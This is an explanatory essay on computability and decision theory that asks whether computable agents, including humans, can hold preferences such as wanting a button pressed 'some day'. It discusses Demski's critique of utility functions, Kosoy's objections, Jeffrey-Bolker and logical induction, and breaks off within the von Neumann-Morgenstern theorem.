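# Are human minds computable, and does that limit which preferences an agent can have?

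## The argument from human computability and the terms it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, an animal, a firm, perhaps a program) chooses or ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Computability theory, a part of logic, studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, however long it takes. Some preferences depend on questions that no procedure can answer in every case, and some writers hold that an agent that works by computation cannot have such preferences. If human minds also work by computation, the same limit applies to people, so any preference that people plainly have must fall within it.

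The argument in this form comes from an exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and a rational agent's preferences amount to a computable function that gives each configuration a number. Ben Pace, who reviewed the post and admired it, remarked that he could not recall why computability mattered. Demski replied that he had included it partly because it came so naturally to the LessWrong community of about 2014. People there, he thought, would readily say that they had no idea what an uncomputable human utility function could be, "unless you think the brain is uncomputable". Demski does not share this intuition. He wrote the post in response to another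 alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), who had said much the same around 2019.

The intuition can be written in steps as a transfer argument, which applies a limit on computable agents to people. K stands for any kind of preference that someone claims a computable agent cannot have.

1. Human minds are computable.
2. A computable agent cannot have preferences of kind K.
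3. So humans cannot have preferences of kind K.

Someone who accepts both premises has to explain away every apparent case of a person with such a preference, for instance by holding that the person described her wishes imprecisely. But if it seems beyond doubt that people do have preferences of kind K, a reader can instead reject one of the premises. A reader who is confident that minds are computable should conclude that some computable agents have K, and that whoever proved otherwise assumed too much about what having a preference involves. A reader who is certain of the proof about computable agents should conclude that human minds are not computable. This last conclusion needs by far the most justification, because it bases a claim about what brains can do on a report of what somebody wants.

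### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step procedure. It has a finite list of rules, a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. B. Jack Copeland counts six basic operations in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*: the machine can move the tape one square left, move it one square right, read the symbol in front of it, write a symbol, change its state, or halt. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, a machine moves along the row until it reaches a blank square, writes a stroke there and halts. A function is computable if some Turing machine gives its value for every input. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a written description, much as an ordinary computer runs whatever program its user loads. Because programs can be written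 as text, one program can take another as its input.

That makes it possible to pose the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No Turing machine can do this for all cases. To see why, suppose there were a program H that always gave the right answer, printing "yes" if program P stops on input x and "no" if it runs forever. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H prints "yes", D goes into an endless loop, and if H prints "no", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H printed "no" and loops if H printed "yes". H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so H cannot exist.

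Copeland and most textbooks credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many such attributions and examines whether they are right. The transfer argument does not depend on whether they are, but it does matter that the result is about all cases at once. For any single program, some machine gives the right answer, either the one that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no", even if nobody knows which.

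A candidate for K is now easy to construct. Suppose a collector of programs, each complete with its input, would rather own a program that runs forever than one that stops, and is otherwise indifferent between programs. Her preference can be stated in one line, but an algorithm that gave her ranking for every pair would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P runs forever, we could use the algorithm to compare P with a program that obviously loops forever, because she is indifferent between the two exactly when P also runs forever.

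### Numbers, rankings and utilities

An agent's preferences form a preference relation, which ranks options in pairs and allows ties. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild writes P ⪯ Q when the agent finds Q at least as good as P. A utility function represents this ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to better outcomes. For example, if someone ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, a utility function could assign 10 to coffee, 4 to tea and 0 to water.

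The sizes of the numbers start to matter when outcomes depend on chance. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss that brings coffee on heads and water on tails has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so this person would choose the toss over a certain cup of tea. If tea were worth 6 to her, she would still rank the three drinks in the same order, but she would choose the tea over the toss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, then there is a utility function for which the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

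Utilities are real numbers, and most real numbers have infinitely many digits, so "computable" needs a wider definition here. A number is computable if a Turing machine can print its digits one by one, to any length. One third, π and e are computable. Most real numbers are not, because one can put all programs in a numbered list, but no such list contains all the real numbers, as Georg Cantor proved in 1874.

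For a function that takes a real number and returns another, the algorithm has to work from approximations, since it can never take in the whole of its input. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) gives a definition in these terms. A function f is computable if, for every tolerance ε, an algorithm can fix how closely it needs to know x, a margin e(ε), and can then turn any fraction q within that margin of x into a fraction F(q, ε) within ε of the true value:

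|x − q| ≤ e(ε) ⇒ |f(x) − F(q, ε)| ≤ ε

Doubling is a simple case, because knowing x to within 0.005 is enough to know 2x to within 0.01. Every function that meets the definition is continuous, meaning that small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. A function with a sudden jump does not meet it, such as the function that is 1 for every number above zero and 0 for all others. An algorithm that has read 0.0000 so far cannot determine whether a nonzero digit is still to come, and reading more digits may never settle the question. Turing himself tried to define computable functions on the real numbers. *Computability and analysis*, a 2012 study of his legacy, finds his definition essentially the same as one that Andrey Markov gave later, though Turing's reliance on binary digits made his somewhat restrictive.

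Demski applies the same idea to whole worlds. A world is a complete description of how everything is, written as an infinite string of bits. An event is a proposition that leaves other matters open, such as "it rains on day 3". Demski calls a utility function on worlds computable if some Turing machine takes a tolerance ε and a world, prints a fraction within ε of that world's utility, and halts. Suppose an agent likes sunny days, and sunshine on day n adds 1/2ⁿ to its utility. The first ten days' weather then determines the utility to within a thousandth, because all later days together add at most 1/1024. Since the machine has to halt, it reads only finitely many bits, and the bits it hasn't read can change the utility only slightly. If someone wants a button pressed on some day, no matter which, their utility function isn't computable in this sense, because however many days pass without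 a press, the button could still be pressed later.

Lopez-Wild calls an agent computable if one algorithm can compute its probability function and another can compute its utility function. The first takes a coded description of an event and returns its probability, and the second takes a coded gamble or event and returns its utility. He holds that humans, other animals and possibly some algorithms are "most likely computable agents", and regards this as a generous assumption. Computability allows any finite amount of time and memory. He adds that if current work in Bayesian cognitive science is right, people are limited further, to what can be computed efficiently.

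This definition makes it trivially true that a computable agent has no uncomputable utility function. The transfer argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that humans are computable agents in Lopez-Wild's sense, which is a much stronger claim than that a machine could imitate a human being. Someone can believe that a large enough computer could simulate every neuron in a brain and still doubt that the brain contains a utility function of any kind. The remark that Demski reported goes directly from the brain to the utility function, and any argument that does the same needs a justification for that step.

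### What the Church-Turing thesis does and does not cover

People often support the claim that minds are computable by appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward independently in the 1930s. The thesis is that if there is an effective method for finding the values of a function, a Turing machine can compute that function. According to Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2023), a method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in a finite number of steps when nobody makes an error, a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

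In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who calculated for a living, and Turing designed his machine as an idealized model of that clerk at work. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out his assumptions. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, sees a limited number of squares of the paper at once, moves a limited distance between looks, and changes one square at a time. Each step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind", and only finitely many such states matter. Turing argued from these assumptions that a machine could do the clerk's job. The assumptions are plausible for someone calculating by rote, but Turing did not offer them as a description of how people come to love someone or decide what to want.

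Copeland uses the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the belief that the thesis, or some theorem of Church's or Turing's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. He attributes this belief to John Searle, Paul and Patricia Churchland, and Philip Johnson-Laird. Searle argues that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, and therefore the brain. Copeland's counterexample is a Turing machine with an oracle, an imagined device that answers every question of one kind that Turing machines cannot settle. This machine also follows a finite program in precise steps, but no Turing machine can simulate it. The thesis covers only steps that a clerk could carry out. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the most prominent arguments from the thesis to a computational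 theory of mind and judged them unsound. Both writers treat whether the brain computes as an empirical question. Support for the first premise has to come from somewhere else, such as cognitive science or the claim that the laws of physics are themselves computable.

Three positions on that empirical matter dominate the literature. Copeland takes them from Johnson-Laird, and then adds two of his own that involve oracles:

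- The brain is a computer, equivalent to some Turing machine.
- The brain is not a computer, but a Turing machine could simulate it perfectly, as it could simulate a hurricane or the digestion of a pizza. This is Searle's position.
- No computing machine can simulate the whole of the brain's cognitive activity. Roger Penrose defends a strong form of this.

Penrose rejects the transfer argument's premise that minds are computable. Searle grants that a Turing machine could reproduce everything a person does, but he denies that running a program is ever enough for having thoughts with content. On his view, a perfect simulation of a woman who wants coffee need not want anything. Limits on what programs can do would therefore carry over to people, but limits on what programs can want would not. How much of the argument holds on Searle's position then depends on whether a preference is something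 a person does or something she has in mind.

### Three senses of having a preference

Decision theorists have debated this as behaviourism versus mentalism. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) illustrates the dispute with a man called Franz, who leaves his office for a café because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. For a behaviourist, the want and the belief are just a convenient way to describe what Franz does. For a mentalist, they are real states of Franz, as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot see directly. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists, mainly because what a theory is about is distinct from the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up as evidence for theories about the societies that used them.

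On the most literal mentalist view, an agent stores a routine that takes in an outcome and returns a score. Demski sketches the case that utility has to work this way. An agent that searches for the best outcome must be able to evaluate the outcomes it finds, and if the utility function is a module in the brain, something has to implement it. If preferences are stored routines, the second premise holds, since an agent that works by computation cannot store a procedure that computes an uncomputable function. So if the collector is computable, she has no such routine for her ranking. But it is doubtful that people have preferences in this sense. David Lewis, whom Lopez-Wild quotes, thought it most unlikely that any real person could store functions as rich as those in the theory. Mentalism does not require such routines either. Dietrich and List reject replacing talk of mental states with talk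 of brain processes, and a preference can be a real mental state without being a scoring routine.

Behaviourists hold instead that to have a preference is to be disposed to choose in a certain way. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage held that people behave *as if* they calculated expected utilities, and that it does not matter whether they really do. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that such dispositions can causally explain choices rather than just redescribe them, and can explain them better than psychological states do when several different mechanisms in the head would produce the same pattern of choice.

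If preferences are dispositions, the transfer argument works, even on Searle's view. If a Turing machine can simulate a person, it can compute what she would pick from any menu that someone describes to her, provided that she always reaches a decision, so her whole pattern of choices is computable. No record of her actual choices could prove otherwise, because a person makes only finitely many choices in her life, and a program can store them all in a table.

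Strict behaviourism leaves out the collector's wish for programs that run forever. Suppose she tests each program by running it for an hour and keeps the ones that are still going. A strict behaviourist would conclude that she prefers programs that run for more than an hour, which is a computable preference. She would object that the hour was only a test. When one of her programs stops on the second day, she is disappointed and swaps it for another. A behaviourist can add the swap to the list of her dispositions, and if she went on correcting herself forever, her verdict on each program would eventually become correct and stay correct, but she could not always tell when it had.

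Her protest concerns a third sense of having a preference, which is aiming at something one cannot check. She wants something to be true of the program, and her tests are fallible evidence that it is. Much of what people want is like this. A man who plants a wood may hope that nobody will ever fell it. He will die long before the matter is decided, and nobody will ever be able to confirm that he got what he wanted.

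Demski's own proposal fits this sense best. He finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even roughly, and much easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions". On his account, an agent needs estimates of how good various events would be and a coherent way to revise them as evidence comes in, but it doesn't need to score complete worlds. The collector can do this by giving each program some probability of running forever, raising it as the program keeps running, and using it to choose. With suitable starting probabilities, every step is computable.

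A defender of the reductive view will reply that she has a computable rule for guessing and a sentence about eternity, and that only the rule affects what she does. But the sentence affects what she does too. Because of it, she counts a program's stopping on the second day as her mistake, would pay for a better test, and would drop the one-hour rule if someone showed her a more reliable one. A computer program could be built to behave in the same ways. If behaving this way is enough to have the aim, the second premise is false of preferences in this sense. If it is not enough, the defender needs to identify what the collector has that the program lacks, and show that a computable mind could not have it.

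## Wanting a button to be pressed some day

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski describes an agent that wants a button to be pressed some day. The days go on forever, and the agent's utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. On any given day, it loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if it waits every day, it ends up with −10. Demski borrows the example from the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about agents that try to predict their own later decisions.

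A world here is a string with one bit for each day, which is 1 if the button is pressed that day and 0 if it isn't. In the world 0000001000…, the button is pressed on day 7. In the all-zero world, 0000…, it is never pressed.

### Why no algorithm can score every world

The obvious program reads the string from the left and prints 10 when it finds a 1. In the all-zero world it reads forever and prints nothing. No program can do better, and the proof is short.

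Suppose a program F computes this utility. We set the tolerance to 1 and give F the all-zero world. F then has to print a number between −11 and −9 and halt. It reads only finitely many bits before halting, so it reads nothing past some day n. Now we give F a different world, with zeros for the first n days and a press on day n+1. F reads the same bits as before, so it goes through the same steps and prints the same number, which is at most −9. The right answer is 10, so F is off by at least 19.

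F fails here because it lacks the information, whereas the proof about the halting problem involved a program that had to examine another program. A historian with unlimited patience would fail in the same way if they read the record day by day and had to give a final verdict at some point.

F could do something weaker, which is to display −10 from the start and switch to 10 if it ever found a press. It would change its display at most once and would end up right in every world, but as long as it showed −10, nobody could tell whether it would later switch. Such functions are called limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of fractions that converges to the right value, with no guarantee of how fast. The collector's preference for programs that run forever is also limit-computable.

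The proof works for any utility function with a jump in it. Let U be computable, choose a tolerance ε, and let the machine run on some world w. It halts after reading at most the first n bits and prints a fraction q within ε of U(w). On any other world v that begins with the same n bits, it prints the same q, which must also be within ε of U(v). So

|U(w) − U(v)| ≤ 2ε

whenever v and w agree on the first n bits. This is what it means for U to be continuous: a long enough finite part of a world's description fixes its utility as accurately as we like. The result does not depend on details of Demski's definition. In the standard theory of computing with infinite strings, as *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) describes it, a machine computes a function if it can write any initial part of the output in finite time, and the same argument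 applies.

A utility function can be continuous and still uncomputable. Suppose we number all programs, and a 1 in position k of the world adds 1/2ᵏ to the utility if program k halts and nothing if it doesn't. Late bits matter very little, so this utility function is continuous. But if a machine could compute it, we could find out whether program k halts by evaluating the world whose only 1 is in position k. An agent could therefore lack a computable utility function because the function has a jump or because computing it would require solving the halting problem, and the button involves only the jump.

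### A fixed limit on how far a rule looks

The continuity theorem allows n to vary from world to world. In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) prove something stronger for a closely related case. They study a decision maker who meets alternatives, such as job offers or recommendations, one at a time in an infinite sequence, and whose decision depends on what has come up. There are finitely many alternatives, but each can appear any number of times. A stopping rule is a way of deciding that settles every possible sequence after finitely many items, though the number of items may depend on the sequence. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee show that every stopping rule has a fixed number k such that it never needs to look past item k, whatever the sequence.

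The proof is by contradiction. The beginning of a sequence is open if it does not yet settle the decision. If there were no fixed limit, there would be open beginnings of every length. Since there are only finitely many alternatives, infinitely many of these open beginnings must start with the same item, infinitely many of those must also share their second item, and so on. The shared items, in order, form an infinite sequence whose beginnings are all open. The rule never reaches a decision on that sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it is a stopping rule.

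It follows that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on, can carry out any decision rule that some Turing machine can carry out on every sequence. Besides its starting state, it needs at most one state for every possible beginning of up to k items, which makes 2,046 for two alternatives and k = 10. Often far fewer are enough. A rule that picks whichever of two alternatives appears twice first needs only five besides the starting state.

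For utilities, the same reasoning gives a cut-off date. A machine that computes the utility to within 0.01 halts on every world, so there is a day N beyond which it never reads, whichever world it is given. Two worlds with the same first N days can therefore differ in utility by at most 0.02, even if in one of them everything the agent values ends on day N+1. A smaller tolerance makes the cut-off later but never removes it, so an agent whose utility is computable in Demski's sense has to discount the far future almost entirely. Its utility also has an upper limit, which excludes preferences with unbounded stakes.

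Bhardwaj and Chatterjee's result needs both of their assumptions, that there are finitely many alternatives and that every sequence of them can occur. With infinitely many alternatives, a rule could read a number m from the first item and then look at item m. This rule always stops, but there is no fixed limit on how far it looks. The second assumption fails if we know for certain that a press will come. A program could then search for its date and always finish, but with no limit on how long the search might take.

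Bhardwaj and Chatterjee give an example, with the same structure as the button case, of a decision rule that is not a stopping rule. The rule chooses a favourite alternative, x*, if it appears anywhere in the sequence, and otherwise chooses the first item. On a sequence without x*, the decision maker waits forever. For the same reason, always choosing the best alternative in the sequence is uncomputable in their setting. They find the x* rule implausible for someone who examines alternatives one by one, and they treat computability as a standard that choice in this setting should meet.

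That is reasonable for someone who has to pick a job after looking at the offers. Demski's agent, however, acts as the days go by. Each day it has to decide whether to press the button, and it can do that without ever evaluating the whole of history. The theorem therefore limits how well an agent can score complete worlds, but doesn't directly limit what it can decide on day 3.

### Other ways to describe a world

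The uncomputability might result from bad notation. If the first bit of a world's description recorded whether the button is ever pressed, and the daily record followed, a program could read the utility off the first bit. In the discussion below his post, Demski objected that a 1 followed by endless zeros describes no world, because the first bit indicates a press that never comes. He challenged a commenter to find a language that gives every world a description, makes the button's utility computable, and has no invalid strings.

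Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that no such language exists, provided that a program can still work out from a description what happened on each day. Suppose there were such a language. We could write a program that computes the utility from the description and stops if it is −10. If it is 10, the program decodes one day after another until it finds the press, and then stops. Since every string describes a world, this program stops on every string. So there is a fixed limit on how many bits it reads, and its run can go in only finitely many ways. This means there is a latest day on which a press can happen in any world the language describes. But in some worlds the press comes later than that, so the language doesn't describe every world, which contradicts our assumption.

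Another option is to describe a world by a program that prints it. One commenter imagined an agent that stands outside a universe and chooses which program the universe will run. A program is finite, so the agent can read all of it, and the program for the all-zero world is very short. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (2014) shows that a program for an infinite object carries at least as much information as the object itself written out on an endless tape. The useful extra information amounts to an upper bound on the object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

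No algorithm can compute the button's utility from the text of every program that prints a world. For any program P, we can write a second program that prints a world with a 1, marking a press, on day n if P halts at exactly step n, and a 0 otherwise. The button is pressed in that world if and only if P halts, so an algorithm that computed the button's utility from program texts would solve the halting problem. The agent has all the information about the world but lacks a general method for working out whether the button is ever pressed. Demski similarly remarks that an agent that knows its own source code may still be unable to tell whether it will ever press the button.

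Rice's theorem generalises this. If a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide which programs have it. A commenter on Demski's post used a version for utilities: if an algorithm computes a utility for every program, and the utility depends only on what the program does, then every program gets the same utility. To see why, let L be a program that runs forever and prints nothing, and suppose that some program A has a different utility from L. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently and then, if P halts, does whatever A does. This new program has A's utility if P halts and L's if it doesn't, so computing its utility closely enough to tell the two apart would solve the halting problem.

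The theorem covers all programs, including those that print three days and then get stuck, so it rules out nearly every preference about programs, even the harmless one for sunny days, where sunshine on day n adds 1/2ⁿ. If we consider only programs that print forever, we can compute the sunny-day utility by running the program for long enough and adding up. The button's utility is still uncomputable, because the programs in the halting argument print forever. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can compute a utility that, like the button's, is discontinuous on the worlds that such programs print, even when the algorithm has the program text to work with.

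One commenter proposed leaving the days out of the utility function. If the agent cares only whether the button is ever pressed, the commenter argued, the function needs just two possible inputs, "pressed" and "not pressed". Any computer can store such a function as a table with two rows.

Demski replied that an agent observes one day at a time and never observes whether a press comes at all, so a set of two worlds is too small to represent what it sees. He also changed the example so that two outcomes no longer suffice. Each day now has a rich description, and the agent gets a small reward that depends on how good the day was, discounted so that all the rewards together never outweigh whether a press comes. The commenter answered that the worlds in the utility function need not be the same as the facts the agent has beliefs about, and that he was content to move all the complexity into the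 agent's probabilities. Demski noted that they then hardly disagreed. An agent that values "a press comes some day" as a single item and estimates its probability as the days pass no longer has the kind of utility function he was arguing against.

### Valuing events

Demski's own solution is a version of decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, the agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events. Given two events, there is also the event that both happen, the event that at least one does, and the event that the first does not. The framework doesn't require complete worlds. A world would be an event so specific that no detail could be added to it, and the axioms assume that no such event exists.

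In the usual theory, we start with a utility for each world and calculate an event's expected utility by averaging over the worlds in which it happens. Jeffrey and Bolker start with the utilities of events and require them to fit together. Let E be an event with a probability above zero, and let A be any other event that might or might not accompany it. Then

U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E)

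If a picnic is worth 8 in sunshine and 2 in rain, and both are equally likely, the rule makes the picnic worth 5. An agent can check this without an opinion about where each raindrop is.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* applies this to the button. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to there never being a press, and a probability of 2^−(t+1) to a first press on day t, which is 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on. These add up to 1. Suppose that n days have passed without a press. The remaining probability of a press is 2^−(n+1), the probability of never is still 1/2, and dividing the first by the sum of both gives the new probability that a press will come:

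P(press some day, given none in n days) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

The expected utility is 10 times this probability minus 10 times the probability of never, which comes to 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

| Days without a press | Probability of any press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

The numbers also satisfy the averaging rule. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance of a press on day 1, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of no press that day, worth −10/3. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, which matches the table.

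A pocket calculator can do all of this, although no algorithm can compute the utility function on worlds that would justify it. The example is a little odd as a model of the agent's own choices, as Demski knows, because pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth less, so the agent presses on the first day. The probabilities make more sense for a spectator who wants somebody else to press. But the example is still enough for a counterexample. If having the preference means valuing the event and revising the estimate coherently, then a computable agent can have it, and the second premise of the transfer argument is false for this K.

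One commenter found the framework unnatural. When he considers an action, he thinks about the likely outcomes and how good each would be, and Jeffrey and Bolker seemed to be asking him to pretend he didn't. Ben Pace reported the opposite experience. When he chooses between a video game, some work and the piano, he pictures what each would be like, but he doesn't then apply a utility function to the picture. Such introspection can't settle much about how the brain makes choices, but it shows that scoring complete outcomes isn't an obvious fact about human thought that a theory of preference has to respect.

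### A random program presses the button

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, objected that Demski had picked a convenient set of probabilities. In her counterexample, someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly before day 1 to write a random program, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate this process quickly. It can also calculate the exact probability of a press by any given date, because a program can read at most n coin tosses in n steps.

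The probability that a press ever comes, however, is not computable. It is the probability that a random program halts, a number that Gregory Chaitin defined and that mathematicians write as Ω. A machine that could compute Ω to any accuracy would solve the halting problem. Suppose we knew the first k binary digits of Ω. We could run all programs side by side, and each time one halted, add the probability of tossing that program, which is 1/2 to the power of its length. Eventually the total would reach the number formed by those k digits. Any program of k or fewer digits still running at that point would never halt, because halting would add at least 1/2ᵏ and push the total above Ω.

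The agent's expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, which is also uncomputable. It remains uncomputable after n days without a press, because the new probability and Ω can each be calculated from the other by simple arithmetic. Kosoy asked how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expectations an agent needs are computable. Her example shows that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework doesn't by itself make those expectations computable.

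Demski's framework lets the agent respond, but only by giving up a rule of standard probability theory. Under that rule, the probability of a press on some day must equal the sum of the probabilities for the individual days, even when there are infinitely many. Demski would not hold an agent to this rule, because the agent can never check more than finitely many terms. Without the rule, the agent can give "a press comes some day" any computable probability p that is not below the probability of a press by any particular date. Those probabilities rise towards Ω, so p must be at least Ω. Since p is computable and Ω isn't, p must be greater than Ω.

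The excess never goes away. Suppose Ω were 0.6 and the agent chose 0.7. As days pass without a press, the agent's probability of a press falls towards (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 but always stays above it, while the correct probability falls towards zero. No finite set of bets would expose an inconsistency in the agent's beliefs, because the agent can always believe that the press is yet to come.

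So Kosoy is right that a computable agent can't have the correct expectations in her example. That doesn't settle whether it can have the preference, since the agent, like the collector, can aim at something it estimates badly. Its errors are in its beliefs about when random programs halt, and people's beliefs about that are no better.

### What logical induction guarantees

Demski regards the Jeffrey-Bolker framework as a step towards a theory based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) starts from a defect in ordinary probability theory. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the laws of arithmetic, so the rules of probability require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure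 of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit isn't that sure.

*Logical Induction* (2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proofs. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader who bought one share a day would make 50 cents on each share once the proof appeared, and the total profit would grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. The paper proves that computable logical inductors exist and lists many of their properties.

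Several of these properties bear on the button. The probability the reasoner assigns to each statement converges. It goes to 1 if the statement has a proof and to 0 if it has a refutation. If there is an efficient way to generate statements that are all provable, the reasoner also learns to assign each new one a probability near 1 soon after it appears, often long before the theorem prover gets to it. This includes statements that certain programs halt.

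For programs that run forever, the guarantee is weaker. A logical inductor learns not to expect them to halt within a very long time, but it doesn't necessarily learn that they never will. Suppose a program controls the button and never halts, but the trusted theory can't prove this. Then the price of "a press comes some day" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If it fell towards 0, a trader could buy a share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12½ and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for one dollar in total. Because the theory can't rule out that each share will pay a dollar, the rules count this as an unlimited profit. The reasoner therefore continues to assign some probability to a press that will never come.

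Logical induction gives Kosoy's agent a sensible way to form expectations about Ω, but in the limit its expectations are too high, much like those of the agent that chose 0.7. If the theory could refute every overestimate of Ω, a machine could compute Ω by searching through the theory's proofs and closing in on it from above as well as below. But Ω is uncomputable, so the theory cannot refute some overestimates, and the agent keeps giving them some credence.

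The program that displays −10 until it sees a press does better in the all-zero world, because it is right from the first day. But before the press it gives every world the same score, even one where the button will be pressed tomorrow. *Logical Induction* similarly points out that it is easy to be right in the limit about which statements are provable, by giving each one probability 0 until its proof turns up and 1 afterwards. It is harder to have good estimates early, when decisions depend on them.

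None of this ensures that an agent using logical induction will press the button. If waiting brings no benefit, any doubt that it will press later is enough to make it press now. Demski warns that if waiting does bring a benefit, the agent could wait forever, because its belief that it will eventually press can be coherent but false. Suppose the utility of pressing starts at 10 and doubles with each day of delay, while never pressing is worth −10. On day 1, an agent that stays 90% confident of pressing on some later day values waiting at 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 or more, and pressing at 10. It will prefer waiting on every later day too. If the possible gain were limited, a doubt that never shrank below some fixed size would eventually make the agent press.

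### Learning to want what one cannot check

Another commenter argued against the idea that an agent has to be able to evaluate what it wants. A general trying to win a war can't calculate the probability of victory from everything he knows, let alone think every plan through to the end, but he can tell that taking a bridge would help. A manager who wants profits weighs the immediate costs and benefits of a decision and ignores most of the later effects. On this account, people normally pursue goals they can't evaluate.

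Demski agreed that the argument for computable utility is weak, but described how its defenders could reply. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, also judges positions without playing every game to the end. It learned to do so from finished games, and somebody had to be able to tell who had won. The general's sense that bridges matter may come from wars that ended. So the defenders can grant that an agent need not compute its utility when it acts, but insist that it must be able to compute it at some point, because otherwise it could never have learned what to aim for.

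An agent can observe that the button has been pressed, but it can never observe that the button will never be pressed, because a press could always come later. An agent that learned only from completed outcomes would therefore never see an example of the outcome it most wants to avoid. That may be a real obstacle for some ways of training a program. It is little obstacle for people, who can come to want something to happen eventually, or never, because they understand the words. For example, a man can hope that nobody will ever cut down the trees in his wood, even though he has never observed a wood standing forever.

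Kosoy's other objection is that discontinuous utility functions are "strange and poorly motivated", partly because they can leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose that pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth −10. Whichever day the agent plans to press it, pressing it a day later would be better, but never pressing it is the worst outcome. This can't happen with a continuous utility function on infinite strings of bits, because some string always has the highest value. Kosoy would also rather understand the computable case thoroughly before anyone extends the theory, and she sees no reason why the preferences of humans, who are only partly coherent, should follow from an elegant formalism.

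When there is no best plan, Demski suggests settling for a limited loss. In this example, an agent that presses on day 100 gets within 0.01 of anything it could have achieved. He allows discontinuous utilities because he wants a theory of rational preference broad enough not to rule out preferences that humans may have, though he admits that he has only an intuition that this breadth will help. The transfer argument doesn't require such preferences to be wise, since a person could have an unwise preference that leaves them without a best plan.

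Kosoy, or anyone else who trusts the computable theory, can still say that people who want a press "some day" really want one within some very long but limited time. We can test this, because if a woman's utility is computable in Demski's sense, there is a date after which she would give up almost nothing to have a press come late instead of never. So we can name later and later dates and ask her how much a guaranteed press on each would be worth to her, compared with no press at all. If her answers shrink towards zero, her wish was continuous. If she values a press equally on every date we can describe, she is treating all of the future alike, and a short program could give the same answers.

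## Ranking gambles with an algorithm

Asking a woman how much a guaranteed press on some date would be worth to her only makes sense if we can turn comparisons between prospects into amounts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when this is possible. Their theorem starts from an agent's ranking of all gambles over some range of outcomes. A gamble gives each outcome a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1. The ranking has to meet three axioms:

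- The agent ranks every pair of gambles, with ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive. If she finds tea at least as good as water and coffee at least as good as tea, she finds coffee at least as good as water.
- If she prefers Q to P, she also prefers a 30% chance of Q to a 30% chance of P when the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. This holds for every percentage above zero. Decision theorists call it the independence axiom.
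- If she prefers Q to P and R to Q, then some mixture of P and R is worse than Q and some other mixture of them is better than Q. This excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

A ranking meets these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that

P ⪯ Q ⇔ E_P[u] ≤ E_Q[u]

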